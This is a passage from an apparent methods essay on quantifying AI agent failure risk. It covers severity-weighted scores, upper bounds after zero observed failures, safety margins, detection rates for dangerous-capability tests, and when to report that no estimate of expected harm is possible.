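where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because violations are "a *tail phenomenon*" that averaging would obscure. But the score is itself an average. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks and one that commits serious violations in 1% both score 0.99. If the minor violation is an untidy file and the serious one is a deleted database, a ratio of four between their weights is far too small.

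Evaluators can avoid much of this by publishing the number of failures at each severity level, with an upper bound on the probability of each level. The bound for the most severe level will usually be based on zero observed failures.

Yu and colleagues also suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a bridge to carry more than its expected load. A margin makes sense when the test probably misses some weaknesses. But the failure rate on prompts written to provoke failures may be far above the rate in ordinary use, so it isn't necessarily a lower bound. Evaluators have to adjust the rate for real traffic before adding a margin.

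### Bounds, scenarios and no estimate

An upper bound on the failure probability is often enough if the developer can limit the harm of a single failure. Suppose an agent can spend at most $1,000 per task. After 1,000 runs on representative tasks without a failure, the failure probability is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, so the expected loss from overspending is at most $3 per task. The same 1,000 runs gave a useless bound for the catastrophe model. The bound is useful here only because of the spending limit, which the developer can set without running any tests.

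Lower bounds are useful in tests of dangerous capabilities, where one convincing demonstration can matter more than any average. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models such a test as reporting the highest level of danger it detects. This estimate can be too low but, in the model, never too high. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r per unit of danger, the chance that the estimate is within d units of the true level is 1 − exp(−r × d). That is 63% if r × d = 1 and 95% if r × d = 3. A developer can act on a detected danger immediately, but should consider how sensitive the tests were when interpreting a failure to detect one.

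Scenarios are better when severity depends on events outside the test. Repeating the test cannot show how many people would act on a harmful answer, or how far an attack on a hospital's computers would spread. An evaluator can describe a specific chain of events, state which steps the tests support, and calculate the harm under several assumptions. In the Pareto example, the evaluator would report an average harm of about 1,700 units if the limit is 1 billion and 3,300 if it is 10 billion, and state that the data do not support one limit over the other.

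When two assumptions fit the data equally well but would lead to opposite decisions, a single estimate of expected harm would mostly reflect the evaluator's choice between them, so the honest report is that no estimate is possible. The best argument against leaving the number out is that someone still has to decide, and any decision implies some view of the risk. Readers may also take a missing number for zero. The report should therefore explain why the number is missing, rather than give a sample mean of zero in its place. For the catastrophe model, the evaluator could report 1,000 clean runs, a failure probability of at most 0.3%, a possible harm of 1,000,000 units per failure, and no usable estimate of the expected harm. This would give a developer grounds to restrict what the AI model can do before releasing it, which a reported risk of zero would not.
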